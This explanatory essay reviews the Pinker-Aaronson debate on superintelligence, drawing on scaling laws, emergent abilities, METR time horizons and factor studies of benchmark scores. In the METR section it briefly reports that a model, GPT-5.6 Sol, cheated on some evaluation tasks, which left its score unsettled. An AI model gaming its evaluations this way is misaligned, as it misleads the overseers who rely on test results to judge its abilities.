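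Barak observed that performance usually rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size improves performance by a similar amount. His main evidence was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which guessing scores roughly 0 and an expert scores roughly 100. On one group of tasks, models gained about four points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Barak concluded that a company that had built a virtual sixth-grader should expect a virtual seventh-grader the following year, not an Einstein.

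A model with ten times the parameters also needs about ten times the data, so it costs about 100 times as much to train. At four points per tenfold increase in parameters, going from 20 points to 80 would take 15 increases and multiply the cost by $10^{30}$. Nobody could pay for that, so either the curve had to get steeper or something besides size had to improve. Barak saw some evidence of a steeper curve in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which had improved faster than the trend.

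He guessed that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough for a first system that could replace many workers. If GPT-3 had cost $5 million to train, a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Reliability was another obstacle, because errors build up in a long conversation just as they do in a long word problem. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, compared with 82% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

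Barak also estimated that using a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $100 to $1,000 per hour. He assumed that the model would have to produce its reasoning as well as its answers, since a worker thinks more words than they say, and that it might have to make 10 to 100 attempts and choose the best. He believed that generally useful AI was probably achievable but would take "more than sheer scale".

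These were rough calculations at 2022 prices, but later evidence supports the logarithmic pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models from 21 families, or sets of models built in the same way at different sizes. Within each family with a known amount of computation, a combined benchmark score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that computation. But some families gained much more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

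### Sudden abilities

A steady rise in an average can hide sudden jumps on particular tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters did very poorly at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. The ability to do four- and five-digit sums appeared only in the full model, with 175 billion parameters.

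One example from Wei and colleagues bears directly on the dispute between Marcus and Alexander. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later did much better than chance without the design change they had proposed, so a larger model was enough to overcome a failure that had seemed to require a new mechanism. Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest models still did no better than chance, and they could not tell which of these tasks models would improve on next.

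Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the ability to add improved gradually and predictably.

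Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They found that on six tasks the loss was already improving in small models that scored no better than chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers to overlook. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its experiments scored models on two sets of exam questions by the probability they gave to the correct choice, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Even on this finer measure, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, such as the length of the words small models produce.

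So the marking explains some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly sudden abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers could predict from smaller models. Such a curve is nearly flat at first and steep in the middle, so a researcher comparing only a few models could easily mistake it for a jump. But for anyone who needs the right total, the jump in fully correct answers is what matters, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

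We can't tell from these curves whether Pinker was right about mechanisms. A model might get more digits right because it has learned the rule for carrying, or because it has memorised more sums. Its score could rise smoothly or suddenly in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test it on sums unlike those in its training text or look inside the network.

### Training models to reason

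Since 2024, companies have also increasingly scaled reinforcement learning and the amount of computation a model uses while answering. The reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting "reasoning models" as combining both approaches.

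A model can use more computation on an answer by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. A network like GPT-3 does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a hard problem may need more steps than it can complete before it must output an answer. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that asking for such steps helped, but only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

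A model can also make many attempts, as Barak had expected. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. This helps only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program, can pick out the correct answer.

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 predict how well a model will guess the next token of human text. They don't cover progress from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a problem, even with a chain of reasoning that no human would have written.

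### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually does several times faster.

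On this measure, GPT-3 had a horizon of about nine seconds, and GPT-4, released in 2023, about five minutes. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about these results, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation, but once it takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total.

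METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June 2026, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

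The reliable figures show that useful ability in software has risen enormously, since a horizon of 12 hours is several thousand times as long as GPT-3's. But a model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, and the tasks are neater than most real work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points.

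### Scaling or directed engineering?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly fits Pinker's picture of ingenuity directed at particular problems. Engineers gave the models a new goal, wrote programs to check their answers and found ways to make the training work. Aaronson had asked Marcus to imagine a "GPT-10" built without new ideas, and this training went beyond that. It also supports Barak's view that size alone wouldn't be enough.

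But the new method can train a single model to prove theorems, write programs and answer physics questions, as long as something can check the results. Engineers can then scale the training by adding problems and computation, which improves the model further. A commenter called anon85 had pointed out in 2022 that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, used search because people had built it in. Reasoning models often try one approach, find a mistake and go back to try another, although nobody programmed this search into them step by step.

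Companies changed the size, data, training and software of their models all at once, so we can't tell from METR's figures how much each contributed to the progress. To separate their effects, researchers have to hold one thing fixed. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same computation, so most of Chinchilla's advantage came from dividing it better between parameters and data. The smaller and larger versions of PaLM had the same design, so the larger version's better performance on Word in Context came from scale.

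Ruan and colleagues' formula makes the same distinction. In simplified form, the ability $S$ of a model in family $f$ is

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ depend on how its makers built and trained that family. Scaling increases $C$, while engineering can improve the other two numbers. If a new recipe doubles $\theta_f$, every later tenfold increase in computation also brings twice the gain. Good engineering can therefore make scaling more worthwhile, and it would be a mistake to credit all the progress to one of them.

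The formula comes from models trained to predict text, so it may not hold for reinforcement learning, but companies have clearly needed both kinds of training. Aaronson allowed for this when he expected companies to scale and tweak their models. The record is evidence against the view that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough, and against Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets for separate jobs. It gives more support to Pinker's idea that a system's makeup determines what it can do, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a model has given good advice or looked after a child well.

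## Does the ability of AI models behave like one quantity or many?

Pinker thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or AlphaGo. Aaronson suspected that language models were gaining a single "mathematical ability", since they had learned arithmetic and then word problems, as children do. In 2022 he noted that the models couldn't yet do olympiad problems. They reached gold-medal standard in 2025, well after they had mastered school mathematics, so they were still learning in the same order as children. But this order is only weak evidence of a single ability, because word problems require arithmetic and olympiad problems require school mathematics.

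Ernest Davis's best counterexample was the integral-solving program, which found symbolic integrals but, he wrote, had no idea what a definite integral was. A symbolic integral is a formula, which students usually use to find a definite integral, a number such as the area under a curve between two points. They put each point into the formula and subtract. This last step is much the easiest for them, so a person who could find the formula could also find the number. A machine can therefore have one mathematical skill without an easier one that accompanies it in people. But this program had trained only on mathematical expressions, and the finding might not apply to language models, which learn from text of every kind.

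### Jörg and the basket

The comments below Aaronson's second post also show how hard it is to tell from a few answers whether a model has an ability. Mateus Araújo wanted to know whether GPT-3 could keep track of what someone else believes. In his question, you put two balls and then three more into a basket while Jörg watches, then secretly take one out, and the model has to say how many balls Jörg thinks are in the basket.

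GPT-3 first answered two. When another commenter made it clearer that the three balls joined the first two, GPT-3 assigned about 55% probability to the correct answer, five, and 45% to four, the number actually in the basket. A third commenter told it to work step by step, "using theory of mind", and it reasoned its way to five. But the same instruction led it to a wrong answer on a question about a different Jörg, who adds whenever someone asks him to multiply. GPT-3 wrote that he would say two times three was six, because that was the answer to two plus three. Aaronson had got the correct answer, five, from GPT-3 without the instruction. Araújo then ran the prompts himself and got almost the opposite results.

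Someone who saw only one of these answers could have concluded that GPT-3 understood other people's beliefs, or that it didn't. Researchers need many questions to average out the effects of wording and luck, and many models to find out whether abilities go together.

### Models as test-takers

Several groups have treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as intelligence tests. This lets them use the calculation that finds *g* in human scores to look for a common factor in the models' scores.

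The cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023 with 29 language models of 410 million to 530 billion parameters. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between any two tasks was 0.56. The three-factor description fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of psychology, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

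David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who had criticised the mutualism theory of *g*, used a much larger sample in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut these to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They had expected separate abilities like those in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, but couldn't fit that structure to the data. They preferred to call the general factor "achievement", because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

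In the same year, Ruan and colleagues found that the first principal component explained about 80% of the variation among their 77 models, and the first three together explained nearly 97%.

Two studies from 2026 included newer models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark correlated with that factor at more than 0.76. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered exam questions in many subjects, school word problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variation.

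| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | a few dozen | three overlapping factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | first component, about 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | single factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component, 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different methods and tests. But in all the studies, language models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

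So Pinker's question has a kind of answer. Krakauer put his 19 models on a scale from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to GPT-3, scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both scored 100. Like an IQ, the score gives a model's place in a particular group. GPT-4's score would change if Krakauer added a stronger model, even though GPT-4 would be the same.

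### What holds the scores together?

The general factors in these studies explain more of the variation than *g* does in people, but that doesn't mean AI models have more general intelligence. If psychologists tested everyone between the ages of four and 20 together, a single factor would explain far more of the variation than it does among adults, and it would mostly reflect age. Samples of AI models are similarly mixed because they include both small, old models and large, new ones.

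A common factor can also appear among unrelated abilities. Suppose a company sells a bundle of three separate networks, one for exam questions, one for programming and one for translation, and uses more computation to train each of them every year. The three scores will rise together and correlate almost perfectly across successive bundles, even though progress in programming never helped with translation. Computation plays the same role here as price does in Pinker's car ratings.

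A language model is a single network, so its abilities could help each other more than those of the bundle. To see how much of the factor comes from a shared cause, researchers can try to remove that cause from the scores. Kearns did this for size, using 19 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. Some pairs of tasks were very similar, such as one about penguins in a table and one about coloured objects, whose scores correlated at 0.93. Others had little in common, and the average correlation was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters, and correlated only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

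Krakauer did the same for release date, which accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. After he removed the trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation, and all ten pairs of benchmarks correlated positively. A model that scored better in mathematics than expected for its release date usually did so in programming and science too.

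Size and date are therefore only part of the explanation. Neither study controlled for total computation, and the number of parameters is a poor substitute, since Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. Models also differ in the quality of their training data and the skill of their engineers, and both could raise many scores at once.

The best way to find out whether one ability supports another is to change one and see whether the others change. For example, researchers could give a model extra training in geometry and test whether it became better at programming. Correlations between abilities across finished models can't replace such an experiment.

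The choice of tests also makes the factor look stronger. Two of Krakauer's five benchmarks are about mathematics, and all five consist of written problems with checkable answers. Haznitrama and colleagues see the strength of their own factor as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Companies also try to do well on all the benchmarks. A set of tests that included folding laundry, comforting a child and negotiating a contract might produce a much weaker factor.

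Krakauer also objects to tests that don't let models use tools. He compares them to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. A model with a calculator, a search engine and a program for running code may do well in every area, but its high overall score then measures the model and its tools together, which Pinker could call a collection of mechanisms.

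### One factor or three?

Even the number of factors depends on how researchers treat the scores. When Kearns analysed the 19 tasks in the ordinary way, the largest factor explained 72% of the shared variation and the next explained 16%. In the model that Kearns recommends, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominates.

That model differs from the ordinary analysis in two ways. It takes account of the number of parameters, and it converts the scores to a different scale. A percentage can't go above 100, so scores bunch up near the top. Going from 90% to 99% cuts a model's errors to a tenth of what they were, while going from 50% to 59% removes fewer than a fifth of them, yet both are gains of nine points. A common remedy is to replace a score $p$ with

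$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the first gain is worth 2.4 and the second only 0.36. (Kearns's version also corrects for guessing.)

The dominant factor disappeared mainly because of the change of scale, though Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for model size and that the new model removes it. Changing the scale without including size gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, and the new factors also correlate with size.

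Neither scale is wrong. The percentage shows how often a model will be right, and the other scale may better reflect how hard the last few points are to gain. Kearns's factors also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than principal components did, which is a reason to take the factors seriously. But if a choice of units can turn one main ability into two or three, the number of abilities depends on the units as well as the models.

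### What fell in the "fall of G"?

Krakauer calls his first component G. Over time, G explained less of the variation among AI models released at about the same time. The models' overall scores kept rising, though his title might suggest that they became less capable.

| Release period | Share on five benchmarks | Share on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
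| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | not calculated | 64% (4 models) |

His explanation is that companies had all been training ever larger networks on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far each company had taken this approach. Then the companies began to specialise, some in models that reason at length and others in programming or tool use, and a single number no longer described the differences so well.

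This is plausible, but the groups are tiny. Four models are too few for any statistical test of the last figure, and in the groups that Krakauer could test, no second factor was significant. He did find a significant turning point in early 2024 by adding models to a pool one at a time. But each pool contains nearly all the same models as the one before, which he warns makes the test hard to interpret. In those pools, G always explained at least 90% on the four benchmarks.

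The share can also fall without any specialisation. Suppose that a model's score on each of five tests is the sum of its general strength and a separate part for that test, and that each separate part has a variance of 1. If general strength has a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/10, and the first component explains

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.9}{5} = 92\%$$

If a later group of models is closer together in general strength, with a variance of 2.5, the correlation falls to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and the first component explains only 77%. These are the same percentages as Krakauer's, but abilities are organised exactly as before, and the models have only become more alike in overall strength. Something like this could have happened in 2024, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between his first two periods, which left less room for differences at the top.

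### Is there a mathematical ability?

The factor studies allow a rough test of Aaronson's suggestion that there is a specifically mathematical ability. Kearns explains that if mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other no more strongly than with a history quiz, there is no evidence for a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

After removing G from the scores, Krakauer found that the two mathematics tests did not group together. School word problems correlated with programming (0.53), and competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59). The two mathematics tests also have opposite signs in the second principal component, which explains about 7% of the variation. He interprets this as a division between carrying out a procedure and reasoning about hard problems. It might also be a division between easy and hard tests, because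 most recent models do very well on school word problems.

This isn't strong evidence against Aaronson, because it comes from only 19 models. In Burnell's older sample, the same two tests did belong to one factor, which also covered other kinds of reasoning. So language models may have been gaining something broader than mathematical ability in 2022.

Krakauer also believes that G hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. He points out that after he removed G, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. But most of this follows from the arithmetic. G gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so once it is gone, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is better than its general level on some tests has to be worse on others. If the remaining scores are rescaled to a variance of 1, and $\bar{r}$ is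 the average of the 20 correlations between them (counting each pair twice), then

$$5 + 20\,\bar{r} \approx 0$$

The average correlation should therefore be about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24. This negative average is uninformative, though it is useful to know which pairs stay positive. A real trade-off would make a model worse at one thing as it got better at another, but his models mostly got better at everything.

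### How a strong factor can hide large gaps

A common factor among AI models, like *g* among people, reflects only differences between those tested, so it doesn't capture any weakness that all the models share. An invented example with three models and two tests shows how much the factor can leave out.

| | Written exam | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
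| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 50 | 95 |

Among the models, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, and one component explains 100% of the variation. Yet Model C scores 40 points higher than the person on the exam and 65 points lower on the puzzles. So a perfect common factor doesn't rule out jaggedness, the pattern in which a model far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy.

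C beats B and B beats A on both tests, so we can rank the three models without deciding which test matters more. The ranking of C and the person depends on that decision. If the tests count equally, the person wins by 72.5 to 60, but if the exam counts three times as much as the puzzles, C wins by 75 to about 61. Ability here behaves like one quantity among the models, but we need two to compare them with people.

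Even if the general factor is real, a model with above-average general ability can still score below average on a particular test. If the factor explains 75% of the variation on a test, as it did on average for the 156 models, and scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average in general ability has about a 4% chance of scoring below average on that test. For a person equally far above average, the chance is about 16% if the factor explains 50% of the variation. So general ability predicts a language model's score on a new test better than it predicts a person's, as long as the test resembles those that produced the factor.

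### People and models on the same tests

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The scores help show how a common factor and uneven abilities can exist in the same models, though stronger models have since appeared and may not fail at the same things.

One of the tests was progressive matrices, the pattern puzzles that Pinker said old-fashioned programs could already solve better than people. People got 81% of the picture puzzles right but only about 44% of a set written in letters and symbols. The models did worse on the pictures than on the written puzzles. GPT-5 solved 54% of the written puzzles when it could choose from eight answers and 60.5% when it had to write the answer itself, while Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 38.5% with the same change.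 The patterns were the same in both cases, so even a single puzzle can draw on more than one ability.

In another test, the player searches a set of boxes for a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box it hasn't been in before, so a good player keeps track of which boxes are still worth opening. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a written description along with the picture, even though the description added no information. It could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble getting the information it needed from the picture.

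In the third test, players sort cards by a rule that they have to work out and that changes without warning. More of the models scored within the human range here. The weaker ones usually found the right rule, but then stopped following it or went back to one that had already failed.

In the search for the token, people therefore failed because they had trouble remembering, while models failed because they had trouble using information that was in front of them. Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human pattern was close to zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the strongest models, so jaggedness might shrink as models improve, but two models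 are too few to establish a trend.

General ability was visible in these results too. Across the ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. The picture puzzles alone correlated with those benchmarks at only 0.09, but they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's set of abstract visual puzzles, across the six models with results on it. Correlations from so few models are very imprecise, but these fit the idea that standard benchmarks mostly miss the ability to reason about images.

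This gives some support to Pinker's view that a system's makeup determines what it can do. The models had learned to reason mainly from text, and the parts that process images didn't always provide the information that reasoning required. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help with such a problem, and sometimes it makes performance worse. The four models whose reasoning Haznitrama and colleagues could switch off did better without it on the written multiple-choice puzzles, apparently because long reasoning drew them toward wrong answers.

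### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the jaggedness of AI abilities to argue against any single scale of intelligence. It predicts that AI will keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. On this view, any single number for general intelligence would be arbitrary.

A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. People who can't solve an easy problem usually can't solve a hard one either, but that rule comes from human patterns of ability. Marcus and Davis's collection of blunders showed where GPT-3 was unreliable, but it showed much less about what else GPT-3 could do. Successes call for the same caution, because we can't assume that a machine that wins a mathematics prize can read a bus timetable, as a person who wins one almost certainly can.

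The factor studies limit this argument. A language model's score on one written exam is good evidence about its score on another, so not every task needs a separate measurement. The evidence weakens as the tasks become less similar, and the studies provide little evidence about tasks that no benchmark covers.

They also apply only to models of roughly the same kind. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but would score zero on all of Krakauer's benchmarks, because it can't read the questions. A sample of AlphaGo, a chess program, a translator and a protein-folding program would have no useful common factor. So Pinker was right about AlphaGo but less right about GPT-3, whose successors can be ranked fairly well by a single number, although that number doesn't put them on the same scale as people.

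A rising overall score is therefore a poor guide to when AI will overtake people. In the invented example, the models already beat the person on the exam. If each new model gains another ten points on the picture puzzles, it will take seven more models to beat the person there too. Throughout that time, a single factor could explain all the differences between models. Since superintelligence has to cover nearly all areas that matter, its arrival would depend on the areas where AI is weakest.

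## Was the dispute about meaning, possibility or likelihood?

Pinker never expected superintelligence to arrive, but he gave different reasons at different times. In June 2022 he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. In July he accepted that people could define superintelligence, and would even recognise it if they saw it, but he denied that it was "physically realizable". Soon afterwards, in a message to Aaronson, he argued that it would be enormously difficult to build and hardly worth the effort. Evidence against one of these objections may not weaken the others.

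### Superman and the square circle

In his July essay on Aaronson's blog, Pinker insisted that he wasn't quibbling about a word. Anyone can define "superpower", he wrote, by listing what Superman can do, such as flying, seeing through walls and surviving almost anything, and anyone would recognise Superman on meeting him. But he argued that no single advanced physiology produces all these powers, and that athletes can't acquire them by taking more and more steroids, even though steroids add speed and strength. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the idea of a superpower doesn't help them design any of these machines. Pinker thought we would almost certainly never meet a real Superman, because he is "defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work".

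Pinker also compared superintelligence to miracles, perpetual motion machines and square circles. Aaronson objected that these don't all fail for the same reason. He called a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. By that test a perpetual motion machine, which would run forever without a source of energy, is coherent. We can rule it out only because physicists have discovered that energy doesn't come from nothing. A square circle seems to contradict itself whatever the laws of physics are, and Aaronson didn't consider it coherent. He wanted to know which of the two superintelligence resembled. If Pinker now agreed that people could recognise superintelligence, that was "a big departure" from what Aaronson had understood him to be saying.

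Pinker replied that recognition is a poor test in science. The American judge Potter Stewart applied the same test to pornography in 1964, when he wrote that he knew it when he saw it. Pinker said he could also claim to recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre.

Aaronson had an example that fits this description. Suppose we measure distance as a taxi driver does in a city with a grid of streets, by adding the distance east or west to the distance north or south. The points exactly one unit from the centre are then those where

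$$|x| + |y| = 1$$

If distance is measured only along horizontal and vertical lines, every point on the edge of a square standing on one corner is equally far from the centre, so the square is also a circle. Aaronson argued that an employee whose boss demanded a square circle would have to ask what the boss wanted. He conceded that one could instead call the concept perfectly clear and say that nothing will ever match it.

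Pinker then explained that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". That involves no contradiction or breach of physical law, and it is true of many things before anyone builds them, including nuclear bombs and digital computers, which Aaronson mentioned. Aaronson's 19th-century sceptic, who saw no reason to bundle music, messages and calculations into one device, was right that no existing phenomenon united them but wrong to infer that no future machine would. Aaronson admitted that people had been misled both by imagining too freely and by not imagining nearly freely enough.

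Aaronson also thought we already have superpowers by the standards of a few centuries ago, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a screen in our hands. Pinker could answer that phones, like aircraft, are just tools, but Aaronson believed we can regard them as "mere tools" only because we can still do so much that they can't.

### Do the laws of nature forbid it?

Pinker never named a law of nature that superintelligence would break. Aaronson gave a positive reason, from human evolution, to think that there isn't one. Our ancestors' brains had to fit through the birth canal, and their bodies had to carry and fuel those brains with little energy to spare. Natural selection also favoured abilities that helped them survive and have children, and a talent for algebraic number theory wasn't one of them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain that evolved under these constraints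 had come anywhere near the limits of what physics allows.

Commenters also discussed the constraint on energy. James Cross asked whether an AI could compose Beethoven's Ninth Symphony on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. red75prime replied that GPT-3 needed about 3,000 watts to generate text, but that computers are still extremely far from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At that limit, by red75prime's estimate, the same computation would take about 0.003 watts, so 20 watts could power around 7,000 copies of GPT-3. Nobody knows how to build a computer that efficient, or whether 7,000 copies of GPT-3 could write a good symphony. Still, a basic limit on energy is unlikely to rule out superintelligence.

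The limit might instead lie in the problems. Ilio, another commenter, observed that nobody can be superintelligent at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple. Once a player knows how to force a draw, they cannot improve further. Ilio suspected that Go was similar, since AlphaZero had learned without human examples and still mostly chose the same moves as the best humans. If all human abilities were close to such a limit, a bigger or faster mind would gain little.

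A commenter called F3et answered that nobody had imagined a program could consistently beat top professionals who started with a two-stone advantage. So even after studying Go for more than 2,000 years, people had not been close to the best possible play. This supports Aaronson, because the brain didn't evolve for activities like Go. But it doesn't show how far an AI could surpass the best humans in other fields. Peter Gerdes, for example, understood Pinker to suggest that an AI that reasoned very well would be more like a very clever person, and would hardly be able to steer social movements or take over the world.

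Aaronson's argument is good evidence that the laws of nature allow minds better than ours in at least some respects. It can't show how much better they could be, or that anyone will find out how to build them.

### The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner

Pinker's next argument would hold even if superintelligence were possible. He agreed that it is foolish to declare what technology will never do, as people once did about moon landings. He thought it equally foolish to predict technology from imagination without considering "constraints, costs, and benefits". His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum-cleaner company, predicted that such machines would probably exist within ten years. We still don't have them, and Pinker thought we almost certainly never would, because they would be very hard to make and have little advantage over the ordinary kind.

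Pinker used driving to show how hard a single human ability can be. The goal is simple and the car can respond in only a few ways, yet in 2022 AI still couldn't drive as well as people in general, despite huge investment and an enormous potential market. He told Aaronson to multiply this difficulty by all the other tasks that "everything" would include. He added that the methods behind AI's recent successes would be useless for many of those tasks. For example, nobody could cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

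Aaronson replied that much of this depended on the timescale. His imaginary sceptic would have been right to warn the designers of computers that every planned use would be difficult, because the work took about a century. That warning would not have proved that the idea of a computer was incoherent. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they took much more work than most people expected, so both men had a point.

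Pinker's multiplication also depends on his claim that no single phenomenon underlies all these abilities, so the apparent dispute about a word is really about how hard it would be to build a system that does everything. Suppose that "everything" consists of 1,000 tasks, each as hard as driving. If every task needs its own mechanism, the whole project is 1,000 times as hard as a driverless car. If one shared mechanism accounts for 90% of the work on each task, engineers have to build that part only once, and the project is about 101 times as hard.

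Aaronson had some evidence that a system could gain several abilities without separate work for each. OpenAI hadn't designed GPT for programming, but it could write simple programs in many languages because its training text happened to contain a lot of code. Another commenter mentioned Gato, a DeepMind network that could already perform hundreds of tasks, including playing games and controlling a robot arm. Keenan, who was sympathetic to Pinker, replied that many of those tasks weren't impressive, a fair criticism in 2022.

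Elena Yudovina argued that if engineers had one program as good at physics as Einstein and another as good at politics as Machiavelli, they would still need a way to decide which program to consult, and many real problems involve both subjects. People find this hard even within their own minds. Aaronson agreed that it was an open research question, but expected it to be easier with AI systems than with people, who have separate bodies and interests. If he was right, a superintelligence could consist of many mechanisms and still act as one system.

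### Who would pay for an artificial person?

Pinker also doubted that anyone would gain by duplicating a whole human being, when it was hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well. In June he compared copying human intelligence to copying the human body, "with all its fragility", which he said no mechanical engineer would want to do. In July he asked whether surpassing humans at "everything" included seeking notoriety, vindicating pet ideas and promoting Green, Woke or Christian ideals.

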